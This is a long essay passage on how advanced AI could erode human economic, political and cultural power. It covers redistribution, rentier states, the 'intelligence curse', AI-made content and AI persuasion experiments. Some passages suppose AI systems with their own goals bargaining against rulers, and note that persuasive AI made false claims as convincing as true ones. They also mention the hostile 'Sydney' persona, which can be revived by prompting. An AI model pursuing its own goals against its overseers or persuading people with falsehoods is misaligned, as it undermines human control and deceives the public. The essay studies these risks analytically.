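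European nobles stopped being useful as warriors and administrators long ago, and commenters on the LessWrong essay argued over whether their heirs are still rich. One said that they are, on average. Others replied that people notice the families that kept their estates and forget those that lost them, and listed the French royal family, the Qing dynasty and Native American chiefs as counterexamples. Nobody gave figures for the typical noble family. Britain's monarchs lost most of their power, which fits Duvenaud's argument, but they kept their palaces.

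The treatment of Native Americans is the hardest case for Hanson's argument. The United States took their land while its courts protected settlers' titles to the same land. A legal system can therefore respect property within one group and deny it to another for a long time, as long as it can tell the groups apart, and robots could easily tell humans from robots.

LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) makes a more hopeful argument from the Industrial Revolution. Marx correctly saw that industry was pushing wages down and concentrating capital, but he wrongly predicted a crisis because he did not foresee that liberal institutions, including property rights and democratic government, would adapt. Wages are now far higher than in his time, and power is more widely spread. This is good evidence that institutions can survive economic upheaval, but weaker evidence about full automation, because factories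 always needed workers, who could strike for reforms.

### What public remedies would preserve

Hanson proposes that workers insure themselves privately by buying assets that pay out only if automation suddenly takes most jobs, for example if the share of people in the labour force falls from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent within ten years. Investors who thought this unlikely would buy the other half of the bet. Hanson estimates that if the risk is 1 per cent a year, insuring a job that pays $30,000 a year would cost about $300 a year. At fair odds, however, $300 buys a payout of $30,000, or one year's wage. That would replace the wage permanently only if investments returned 100 per cent a year. Insuring 20 years' wages would cost about $6,000 a year.

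Cash payments from the state would reach people who had bought no insurance. In a 2015 review for Reason magazine, Hanson discusses Martin Ford's proposal to tax the rich and pay the poor a basic income. Such a payment would let people keep buying things, but the government would decide how much they get. Duvenaud also worries about how recipients would treat one another. Today one person's earnings seldom come at another's expense. He told Wiblin that if everybody lived on shares of a fixed fund, they would be like baby birds cheeping for the same food, and each group would have a reason to argue that other ways of life deserved less. He concedes that they could also campaign together for a larger fund.

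A government could hand out capital instead. Piketty told the Roosevelt Institute in 2023 that at the age of 25 everyone should inherit 60 per cent of average wealth, or $150,000 to $180,000 by his estimate. This would give people savings that no later government had to renew, and a say in companies if they bought voting shares. Some would spend it all, though, and without wages they could never rebuild it. Trammell and Patel therefore consider a legal limit on how fast people may spend their capital.

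Under public ownership, nobody could squander their share. Insurance Journal's *Robots Portend Grim Future for Working Class* (2018) recommends a social wealth fund, in which the government uses tax revenue to buy shares in companies and pays the dividends to citizens. A government could do the same with compute by owning data centres, renting them out and sharing the rent. It could also decide who may use them, for example by keeping some capacity for hospitals or refusing to rent to a company that ignored safety rules. Citizens would gain influence over AI only if they controlled the government, since otherwise their rulers would control the data centres as well as the police.

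Taxes on AI use would raise money but would not determine who received it. They appeal to governments because taxes on wages bring in less as the labour share falls. Korinek and Lockwood, whose formula Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) use in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, calculate the largest fraction of national income that taxes on work can raise as

s / (1 + ε × s),

where s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. If ε is 1, a fall in the labour share from 60 to 10 per cent reduces this maximum from 37.5 to about 9 per cent.

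Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that language models process and that AI companies charge for. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The country where the customer lived would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would receive revenue too. Cloud providers would check the number of tokens, which otherwise only the AI company would know. Businesses that use AI to make something else would pay nothing, so that the tax did not discourage investment.

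That exemption would limit the tax if people became a small part of the market. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish a first stage of automation, in which people are still the main consumers, from a second, in which AGI both produces and consumes. Irwin and colleagues design their tax for the first stage because they think only the most extreme forecasts include the second. If machines mostly bought from other machines and those purchases counted as business costs, a token tax would take money from human customers and give it back to them.

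A tax on capital would fall directly on the machine economy, but Albrecht argues that workers would end up paying it. Suppose savers insist on 5 per cent after tax. If the government takes half of all returns, a machine has to earn 10 per cent before anybody will pay for it. Firms then buy fewer machines, so workers produce less and their wages fall. This objection is serious while most people live on wages, but weaker if wages have nearly disappeared, because people without capital would then gain from almost any payment the tax could fund. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, and add that investors could avoid it by building in another country. If capital returned 100 per cent a year, redirecting new investment would leave twice as much capital in the low-tax country within a year.

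Land cannot be moved abroad to avoid tax, but Trammell and Patel think a tax on natural resources could not contain inequality, because it could raise at most about 5 per cent of income. In the example of the thousandfold economy, however, that would be £150 trillion a year, fifty times the old economy's entire output. Shared equally, it would make every household rich by today's standards, while leaving 95 per cent of income to whoever owned the machines.

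Those households would have no more say over the machines than before. Trammell and Patel argue that only redistributing capital itself would spread power as well as income. Somebody with shares in her own name can sell them, vote with them or give them to a cause the government dislikes. A government can cancel future cash payments to anyone who annoys it, and it can also seize shares unless the courts are independent enough to stop it.

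## Whether states would still need their people

People who live on shares or public payments depend on a government that respects their property and keeps paying. Until now, governments have had practical reasons to do so. They need people to pay taxes, serve in armies, staff offices and obey most laws voluntarily, and people have demanded rights and services in return. If AI could replace people in all these roles, rulers would no longer need to meet those demands unless elections and courts forced them to.

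### How rulers came to bargain

The sociologist Charles Tilly traced these bargains to war in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). A European ruler who lost a war might lose his kingdom, and fighting took men, food and money. He could seize some of these, but people hid their grain, ran from recruiters and rebelled, so bargaining was often easier. Assemblies of taxpayers agreed to pay in return for a say in how the king spent the money. Later, governments that conscripted whole populations ended up offering pensions, schools and votes, although nobody had planned a democratic welfare state.

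Rulers gave some people much better terms than others. Dutch merchants could hide or move their money, so rulers had to win them over. In Russia, where there was less trade, the tsars gave landlords control over the peasants and took taxes and soldiers from the peasants by force. The tsars needed their serfs as much as the Dutch state needed its merchants, but serfs could not easily refuse or leave.

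In an earlier essay, *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), Tilly worried about newer states that received weapons and expertise from foreign allies. Their armies could grow strong without the state having to bargain with its population and accept limits in return. A government that bought its army from an AI company would be in a similar position.

European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, von Knebel notes in *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), a review of research on why democracy spread. He also considers the theory that elites accepted democracy because industry needed educated workers, but points out that schooling took decades to yield benefits, which were spread across the whole economy, so a single factory owner had little to gain from it.

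AI could weaken each of the bargains that Tilly describes:

| What rulers need | How people have withheld it | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Hiding income, striking, refusing to pay | A few AI companies provide most of the revenue |
| Soldiers | Deserting, resisting conscription, mutinying | Drones and robots do the fighting |
| Officials and police | Resigning, leaking, refusing orders | Software handles the files and machines patrol the streets |
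| Everyday obedience | Ignoring laws, hiding neighbours from the police | Surveillance makes offenders cheap to find |

The third row matters most when a ruler tries to stay in power illegally. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides during an uprising, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the capital the same day.

### The vote as a promise

War explains why rulers made concessions, but not why they gave people the vote instead of just money. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the vote made the promise to keep redistributing money credible. In the model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that is organised enough to revolt only in some years. A revolt would succeed but destroy part of the economy. The elite can buy off the poor when they threaten to revolt, but everyone knows the payments will stop once the threat passes. If the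 poor have the vote, they can tax the rich every year, including years when they couldn't revolt.

Let y be a poor person's yearly income without help, T the largest transfer the elite can make, q the chance that any later year will be dangerous, and β how much people value next year's income compared with this year's. From a dangerous year onwards, a poor person can expect the equivalent of

y + T a year with the vote, or

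y + T × (1 − β × (1 − q)) a year with payments only in dangerous years.

Suppose y is £10,000, T is £6,000, β is 0.9, and a revolt would leave each poor person with £14,000 a year. The vote is worth £16,000, enough to prevent a revolt. If one year in ten is dangerous, occasional payments are worth only about £11,100, so the elite must extend the vote or face a revolt. If eight years in ten are dangerous, the payments are worth about £14,900, so the elite can keep power by paying.

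Surprisingly, this result means that a well-organised working class may be less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use it to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

Their main historical evidence is British. Introducing the reform bill in 1831, the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In the 1850s, when there was less unrest, most of the House of Commons saw no need for further reform. Riots broke out in Hyde Park in 1866, and the next year parliament increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes then rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to about 19 per cent in 1927, though the First World War must account for some of that. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can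 play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* describes how revolutions in France and parts of Germany in 1848 came just before democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands.

Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the driving force. He cites research finding little correlation between democracy and an armed citizenry, and notes that Libyans owned many guns but still needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. However, this is evidence about guns, and a crowd or a general strike can threaten a government without them.

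If machines could suppress any uprising, q would fall to zero in the model and the elite would have no reason to offer people payments or the vote. People who do not yet have the vote are in the most danger. Those who see their leverage disappearing should use it to demand something permanent, since temporary benefits would soon end.

But the vote is permanent in the model only because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take it back. Their own historical account includes a counterexample, France, which introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup in 1851. They acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that it is difficult to exclude people once they can vote and have formed parties. Part of that difficulty is the unrest it would provoke, which automated policing would reduce. The model therefore can't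 be used to predict whether people would keep the vote, although it helps to explain how they won it.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI would do to most countries what oil has done to some. They define AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which is a lower bar than all of it. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons: people earn them money, and people can threaten their hold on power. AI would weaken both, in roughly these steps:

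1. Firms stop hiring junior staff because AI is cheaper, then lay off more senior layers as it improves. In the end, some boards replace even the chief executive.
2. Income moves from workers to the owners of AI, land and energy.
3. Governments come to rely on taxing AI companies and the firms that use AI, instead of taxing people's wages.
4. Schools, roads and safety nets no longer pay for themselves by making people more productive, so governments have less reason to fund them.
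5. People who have lost their income also lose their bargaining power, and at best they live on charity.

The third step would be visible in government accounts. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine compare this with oil, which supplies about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. They expect budgets to become more like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia as the curse develops.

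They use the fourth step to answer the objection that parents will always want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but that won't help if nobody with money has a reason to pay for schools. They also expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and takes people to drill for it and guard the wells, whereas AI keeps improving and might replace even the guards.

Drago and Laine draw a historical precedent from a paper by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors had the best weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Autonomous weapons might concentrate them again if only a few people controlled the weapons, although cheap drones in many hands could have the same effect as iron.

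The weakest step in the argument is the last one, that states would stop supporting people they no longer needed. Governments already spend money on people who will never repay it, such as patients in hospices. Drago and Laine reply that a state that taxed its AI companies to support its people could fall behind competitors that did not. But if output grew a hundredfold, giving everyone the goods they consume today would take at most 1 per cent of it, which would be a small handicap unless land or energy became scarce. Drago and Laine also say that greed and rivalry have no natural stopping point, which is a reason rulers might neglect people but does not show that competition would force them to.

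Drago and Laine propose ways to keep people useful for as long as possible. Engineers would build tools that need a person to direct them, and make AI cheap enough for individuals and small firms to run themselves. Later, each person would have AI agents that used her knowledge and judgement to earn money for her. The law would ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. Governments would reform campaign finance, speed up courts and legislatures, and prepare ways to share the profits from AI. Drago and Laine also want large public programmes against engineered pandemics and cyberattacks, because they fear a catastrophe would lead governments to put all AI under central control.

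Drago and Laine admit that helping people work alongside AI would not keep them useful forever. A personal agent might eventually earn just as much without its owner's advice. Her income from it would be like a landlord's rent, and the state would need her no more than it needs any other landlord. The proposals could still give people time to strengthen institutions, if they used their influence before losing it. There are signs that they would try. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* reports that Tyler Cowen expects significant popular resistance to automation.

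### What oil states show

A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil and depends little on taxing its people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether such income harms democracy. Countries that exported more oil, relative to the size of their economies, were less democratic five years later, even after he allowed for differences such as income and religion. The pattern held outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities did not.

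Ross found at least tentative support for three explanations. Oil money lets governments keep taxes low and spend generously, so people demand less of a say. It also pays for soldiers and police. And a country can get rich from oil without the education and industrial jobs that help people organise. The first two would apply directly to a government living on AI income. The third might too, if people stopped going to work together.

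Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that comparing countries could not show that oil caused dictatorship. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors found oil there in 1938. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they assembled much longer historical records to compare each country with itself as its reliance on oil and minerals changed. They also compared changes in resource-rich countries with those in similar countries that had few resources. They found that reliance on resources did not promote dictatorship in the long run and might even have discouraged it.

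Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's own data. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and took more of the money. Andersen and Ross found that oil made transitions to democracy less likely after this change, but not before it. This suggests that oil's effect depends on how much of the money reaches the ruler. Ross's later review of the field, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015), concluded that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer, which is a narrower claim than saying that oil turns democracies into dictatorships.

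Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the best-known exception. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials and a critical press, and it put its oil money into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per person.

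Norway is good evidence that institutions can control a large new source of income, but it does not show what would happen if a state no longer needed its people. Most of the Norwegian government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and the state would stop functioning within days if the Norwegians who staff its army, hospitals and tax offices all went on strike.

Dictatorships with similar oil wealth can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share wealth when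 they fear a revolt. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south of the country.

Citizens of the richest Gulf monarchies have free healthcare, subsidised housing and well-paid government jobs, but little influence over who rules them. These countries show that a state can serve its people for decades without giving them much power. But if rulers provide these benefits because they fear unrest, the benefits may not survive automated policing. Drago and Laine add that a ruler who has bought peace can always return to repression.

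Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where they greatly outnumber citizens. Both economies would collapse without these workers, yet they cannot vote and receive far fewer benefits than citizens. States therefore don't always look after the people they need. Rulers in the Gulf provide for citizens they could economically do without, while they can deport migrant workers who cause trouble.

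Owners of oil may also fear democracy more than owners of AI do. Von Knebel suggests that elites resist giving people the vote when they cannot move their wealth out of reach of taxes, and oil fields cannot be moved. AI companies can at least build their next data centre in another country, so their owners may have less to fear from voters, but that would also make them harder for voters to tax.

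### Voting without working

People who lose their work to AI can still vote a government out, and LawAI argues that this would keep giving leaders a reason to serve the public. Its argument uses selectorate theory, developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which starts from the number of supporters a leader needs to stay in power.

Suppose a leader has £100 million to spend in a country of a million people, all of whom can vote. A dictator who depends on 1,000 officers can give each of them £100,000. An elected leader who needs 500,001 votes can give each supporter only about £200, so she would do better to spend the money on a hospital that is worth £300 to each person. Her calculation is the same whether her voters work or not. But AI could make the dictator worse, because if machines replaced most of his officers, he might need to please only ten people.

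Pensioners show that voters can do well without working. In most years since 2011, the British government has raised the state pension by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5 per cent. Retired people cannot strike, but they turn out to vote in large numbers. Workers also expect to retire one day, so they might sympathise more with pensioners than with people who had never worked.

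Established democracies have also proved hard to destroy. *Why Democracies Survive* finds that, from 1920 to 2019, democracies survived backsliding more often than they broke down, and that rich democracies were especially secure. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) uses historical data to estimate that the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States is extremely low. But almost all the countries in such records needed their people's work. Development may have protected democracy because it made people richer, or because it made them harder to do without. Under full automation, people could be rich even if the state no longer needed their work.

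In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) thinks democracy is more likely than not to decline over the coming centuries. States have existed for about 5,000 years, but democracy has been common for only roughly the last two centuries. Some ancient Greek cities were close to democratic for about as long before they lost their democracy. He gives a roughly four in five chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies than today. He does not trust this number much. Anyone counting past reversals would also need to count the trends that lasted, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam.

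Garfinkel's economic argument builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's later work. Landowners had much to fear from democracy, because voters could divide up their estates. Factory owners had less to fear, since a factory is hard to divide and its owner can build the next one elsewhere. They also benefited when the state educated their workers, and had more to lose from unrest, which could halt production all along a supply chain. Garfinkel argues that automation would reverse much of this. Strikes and resistance to conscription would no longer work, and elites would gain nothing from schools. A large class of people living on welfare might also demand much more redistribution, which would give elites a stronger reason to resist democracy. He sees the present as a period between industrialisation and automation in which conditions happen to suit democracy.

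### What holds the rules in place

The disagreement is partly about what makes a constitution work. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit control over institutions, such as voting, from the implicit control people have because institutions depend on them. Pensioners have little implicit control, but their explicit control may work only because other people have both kinds. Suppose a president loses an election and refuses to leave. A court can order him out, but somebody has to carry out the order. Officials may refuse to process his decrees, soldiers may refuse to defend him, and workers may shut down the capital. If machines that obeyed only the president did all these jobs, the court's ruling might have no effect.

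Rules still have some force of their own. Most politicians who lose elections leave office without a strike to force them out. A legislature could also require military AI systems to refuse illegal orders, so that courts could rely on them as they would on soldiers who disobey such orders. The people who trained and updated those systems would then have enormous power, so the rule would need inspectors whom the president could not dismiss.

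In any case, LawAI doubts that rulers would become invulnerable. AI systems might have their own goals and come into conflict with rulers, and new technology might give ordinary citizens more dangerous weapons. Neither possibility is very reassuring. AI systems that bargained with a ruler might do so only for themselves, and weapons that made every citizen a threat would also give governments a reason to watch everyone. Drago and Laine fear that power would become centralised in this way.

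Economic dependence is also not enough to protect a right. After the American Civil War, a constitutional amendment forbade states to deny anyone the vote because of race. By the early twentieth century, southern states had still taken the vote from most Black men, even though the region's farms depended on their work. White officials, courts and police cooperated in excluding them.

### How to tell which view is right

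The clearest evidence would come from people who pay no tax and cannot strike. If votes protect people by themselves, states should treat such groups well where they can vote, and treat them better once they gain the vote. If protection comes from being needed, gaining the vote should make little difference to how they are treated. Researchers could, for example, study whether prison conditions improve when a country lets prisoners vote, or whether care for adults with severe intellectual disabilities improves when it ends bans on their voting. They would have to check that public sympathy had not caused both the new voting rights and the better treatment.

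A region that loses its industry provides the reverse test, because its people keep their votes after their work loses much of its value. If the quality of their schools and hospitals depends on how much tax they pay, it should fall even where they can swing an election. If it depends on their votes, it should hold up best in closely contested seats.

Even a clear result would leave some doubt, because these groups live in countries that still need most of their citizens. A better test will be possible if AI companies start to provide a large share of some democracy's revenue. If Garfinkel's argument is right, spending on adults with no prospect of work will then fall as a share of that revenue, and governments will restrict protest or voting more often. If LawAI's is right, spending will still depend on how people vote. It would also matter whether the police and army still consisted mainly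 of people, since a government that relied on human police and soldiers would still have a practical reason to obey the courts.

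## Who would make, choose and pass on culture

Voters can use elections to protect their interests only if they know what those interests are, and they learn much of that from books, teachers, songs and conversations. Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" for all of this, including beliefs, habits, values, art and media. People make cultural works, choose which ones spread, form the audience, and pass on beliefs and habits, especially to children. AI could take over any one of these four roles without taking over the others.

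Making culture is the easiest of the three roles for AI to take over. An advertiser who needs 30 seconds of cheerful piano can generate it instead of paying a composer, and the result doesn't have to match the best human work if it is cheap and fits the advert.

Editors, radio programmers and friends with good taste used to choose most of the culture people encountered. Recommendation algorithms already choose some of it, and an AI assistant that summarises the news would choose more, because its user would never see what it left out.

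People could also lose some of their role as the audience, though that role seems safer because a song that nobody hears is pointless. If assistants read websites on people's behalf, writers will start writing for the assistants, much as people on social media already tailor their posts to its algorithms.

AI tutors could pass on culture by teaching children history, manners and right from wrong in place of parents and teachers.

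Choosing probably gives people the most influence over culture. Pigeon fanciers have produced extraordinary breeds just by deciding which birds to mate. If AI wrote every song and listeners freely picked the ones they liked, music would still change when their tastes did. Their tastes would make no difference if a machine decided which songs anybody heard and ignored what listeners wanted, even if people wrote every song. Over a generation or two, passing on culture may matter just as much, because those who teach people their tastes and values shape what they choose, which is Lukes's third dimension of power.

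### Ideas that need living people

Kulveit and colleagues fear that culture would become more harmful if AI took over these roles. They treat ideas and customs as competing to be copied, like genes. Some, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread more like parasites, by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by coercion. Until now, both kinds have needed living people to carry them. Communities with ruinous customs tended to lose out to their neighbours, and the customs disappeared with them. This limited how much harm an idea could do and still survive.

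Software can keep repeating an idea whatever happens to the people who believe it. In a hypothetical sect of 5,000 people, fasting kills 30 per cent of members each year. If members recruit newcomers equal to 20 per cent of the sect each year, it shrinks by a tenth annually and has about 1,700 members after ten years. But if chatbots recruit another 500 people a year, the sect stays at 5,000, and 1,500 people die every year. The chatbots need not be especially persuasive, as long as they keep recruiting after members die.

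That sect still needs human recruits, whereas an idea that AI systems passed among themselves would need no human believers. Kulveit and colleagues see an early hint of this in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. But people did much of the spreading, and AI companies now usually adjust their public models to keep Sydney from appearing. The case shows that machines can easily copy a pattern, but not that the pattern can spread against people's wishes.

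AI might also speed up the competition between ideas. A campaign could test thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory and keep whichever held people's attention longest. Societies took decades to learn to recognise spam and crude propaganda, but would have much less time to learn to recognise each new trick.

One objection is that harmful ideas have often thrived when only humans spread them. Foot-binding crippled Chinese girls for centuries, but it improved their chances of marriage and did not destroy the communities that practised it. Beliefs that justified slavery enriched the people who held them. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the old limit was far from perfect and that harmful customs usually survive by offering some benefit.

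The objection shows that people would lose a weaker protection than the argument first suggests. The need for human carriers limited ideas that destroyed whole communities, but it did little to protect a community's weaker members and nothing to protect its victims elsewhere. AI could still help the most self-destructive ideas last longer. But some of the old limit would remain for as long as AI needed people to run power stations, because an idea that killed those people would eventually leave the AI systems carrying it without power.

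### Flourishing at the margin

Human culture could also lose importance without becoming more harmful. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of the Indigenous cultures of North America, which are flourishing in some ways but have little influence on the countries around them. Human artists might likewise do some of their best work for small audiences, or direct AI systems, while AI produces most entertainment and teaching material.

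A culture can be marginal and still run its own affairs. Icelandic novels have little effect on world culture, but Icelanders run their own schools, broadcasters and publishers. Indigenous peoples lost far more than prominence. Governments in the United States and Canada attacked their ability to pass on their culture by sending many of their children to boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own languages. The comparison suggests that people could tolerate having a small share of culture if they still controlled how their children grew up.

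The comparison is also optimistic in one respect, because the larger culture around Indigenous artists is human too, and outsiders can learn to love their work. A culture made by AI systems for other AI systems might contain nobody who could learn to love work made by humans.

### How much AI makes, and how much people read or hear

AI already produces a large share of what appears online, but it seems to account for much less of what people read and hear. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 per cent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, based on 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

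Detection software makes mistakes in both directions, so researchers have to correct the share of pages it flags. In its simplest form, the correction is

p = (f − e) / (s − e),

where p is the true share of AI pages, f the share that the detector flags, e the share of human pages it flags by mistake, and s the share of AI pages it catches. Visokay and colleagues measured e mainly on pages from before 2022, when AI wrote almost nothing on the web, and s on texts of known origin. Their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages and caught about 72.5 per cent of fully AI-written English texts. If it flagged 25 per cent of a group of English pages, the true share would be about 30 per cent.

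Their full model adds a second detector for English and lets the error rates vary with the type of page. It gives a range of 22.9 to 24.4 per cent for the whole web. That range may be too low, because the two detectors tend to miss the same AI texts. The estimates are least reliable for other languages, in which the main detector caught only 36 per cent of AI texts.

AI text is most common on pages that few important sites link to, such as those of hair salons and dog walkers. On the least connected sites, 27.5 per cent of pages contained it, compared with 11.6 per cent on the most connected ones, which include Harvard and the Internet Archive. Somebody who followed links at random would visit the most connected sites far more than their share of pages suggests, and so would find AI text on less than 24 per cent of the pages they visited, the figure for all pages. Real readers don't click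 at random, so this is only indirect evidence of what they read. The 24 per cent also includes pages whose human authors only used AI to revise their text.

Among new English-language articles, however, AI's share rose sharply at first and then held roughly steady from early 2025 to early 2026, according to figures from the company Graphite cited by Visokay and colleagues. AI's share of the whole web can still rise as new pages replace those written before language models existed. That replacement would not explain why the rise has sped up, but AI may be spreading faster on shop and company pages, which are not articles. Newspapers use less AI. An audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, also cited by Visokay and colleagues, detected it in about 9 per cent, mostly in small local papers.

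The gap between production and consumption is much wider in music. The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to its press release *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (CelebrityAccess, 2026) reports that Deezer found up to 85 per cent of those streams to be fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8 per cent across its whole catalogue. Fraudsters typically have bots play the tracks to collect royalties, so most streams of AI music come from bots. If the 85 per cent figure still holds, people listening to AI tracks account for less than half a per cent of all streams.

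Listening to AI-generated music may be growing from a low base. In late 2025, Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* put AI tracks at about 0.5 per cent of streams. A song made with the AI music generator Suno reportedly reached number one on the American iTunes chart in April 2026. However, Simpson notes in *Daily deliveries keep increasing* that so few people now buy music on iTunes that the song may not have sold many copies.

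Deezer's figures do not show that listeners reject AI music. They come from Deezer's own detector, which it also sells, and Deezer does not recommend the tracks it detects. In a test it commissioned in 2025, 97 per cent of people could not tell two AI songs from a human one. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that, among more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, 57 per cent already had at least one AI track in their playlists. In the survey itself, 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had none. One track is a low threshold, but many people have evidently chosen AI music without knowing it.

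Listeners who cannot tell AI music from human music have to rely on labels and on the companies that run the platforms, and many Deezer users might not notice if the company dropped its policy. Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* reports that Bandcamp has banned AI tracks and Tidal no longer pays for them. AI now makes much of the new music, but people at a few companies still decide how far it spreads.

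### Whether people start to write like machines

AI could also change how people use language. Kulveit and colleagues note that it suggests phrases to writers and influences the language of people who converse with it. The clearest change so far is that people let it write for them. Visokay and colleagues tested their detectors partly on 258 essays and scientific texts that recruited authors wrote with language models. The model produced 77 per cent of the words or word fragments in the median text. These authors had agreed to work with AI, so other people may use it much less.

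Web pages are poor evidence of whether people's own habits are changing, because a salon owner who has AI write her website may talk just as she did before. Unscripted speech and supervised handwritten exams would be better evidence. Researchers could check whether words that language models overuse have become more common in them since late 2022, and whether those words spread first among heavy users of AI. Without the second check, researchers could mistake an ordinary change in fashion for the influence of AI.

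If people picked up the style of language models, detectors would also mistake more human writing for AI. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the question was still unsettled when Visokay and colleagues wrote.

### What a persuasive machine can change

People also pass on beliefs by arguing for them, and AI now does this better than skilled people, at least in writing. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A comparison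 group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
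| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Each lead has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research, and the best could win £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

The AI seems to have won by giving more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell which persuaders were making things up.

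In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

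These results are good evidence that AI could replace people who persuade strangers by text. Influence over a culture also depends on how many people an AI reaches and how often. If a campaign had one such conversation with 5 per cent of the population, and the effect faded as it did here, ten months later average opinion would have moved by less than a tenth of a point. It would also be hard to get people to spend 14 minutes on a political conversation without paying them. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and the experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations on the same subject accumulate.

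It also matters who decides what the AI argues for. In the experiments, the researchers decided. Elsewhere it might be a political party, and if its rivals used equally good AI, the effects might partly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company supplying both sides could still favour one by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Human canvassers would then have lost their role and the public some of its influence, while the company's managers would have gained a great deal of influence. AI could also help a small charity compete with a rich one by making persuasion cheaper.

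### Companions

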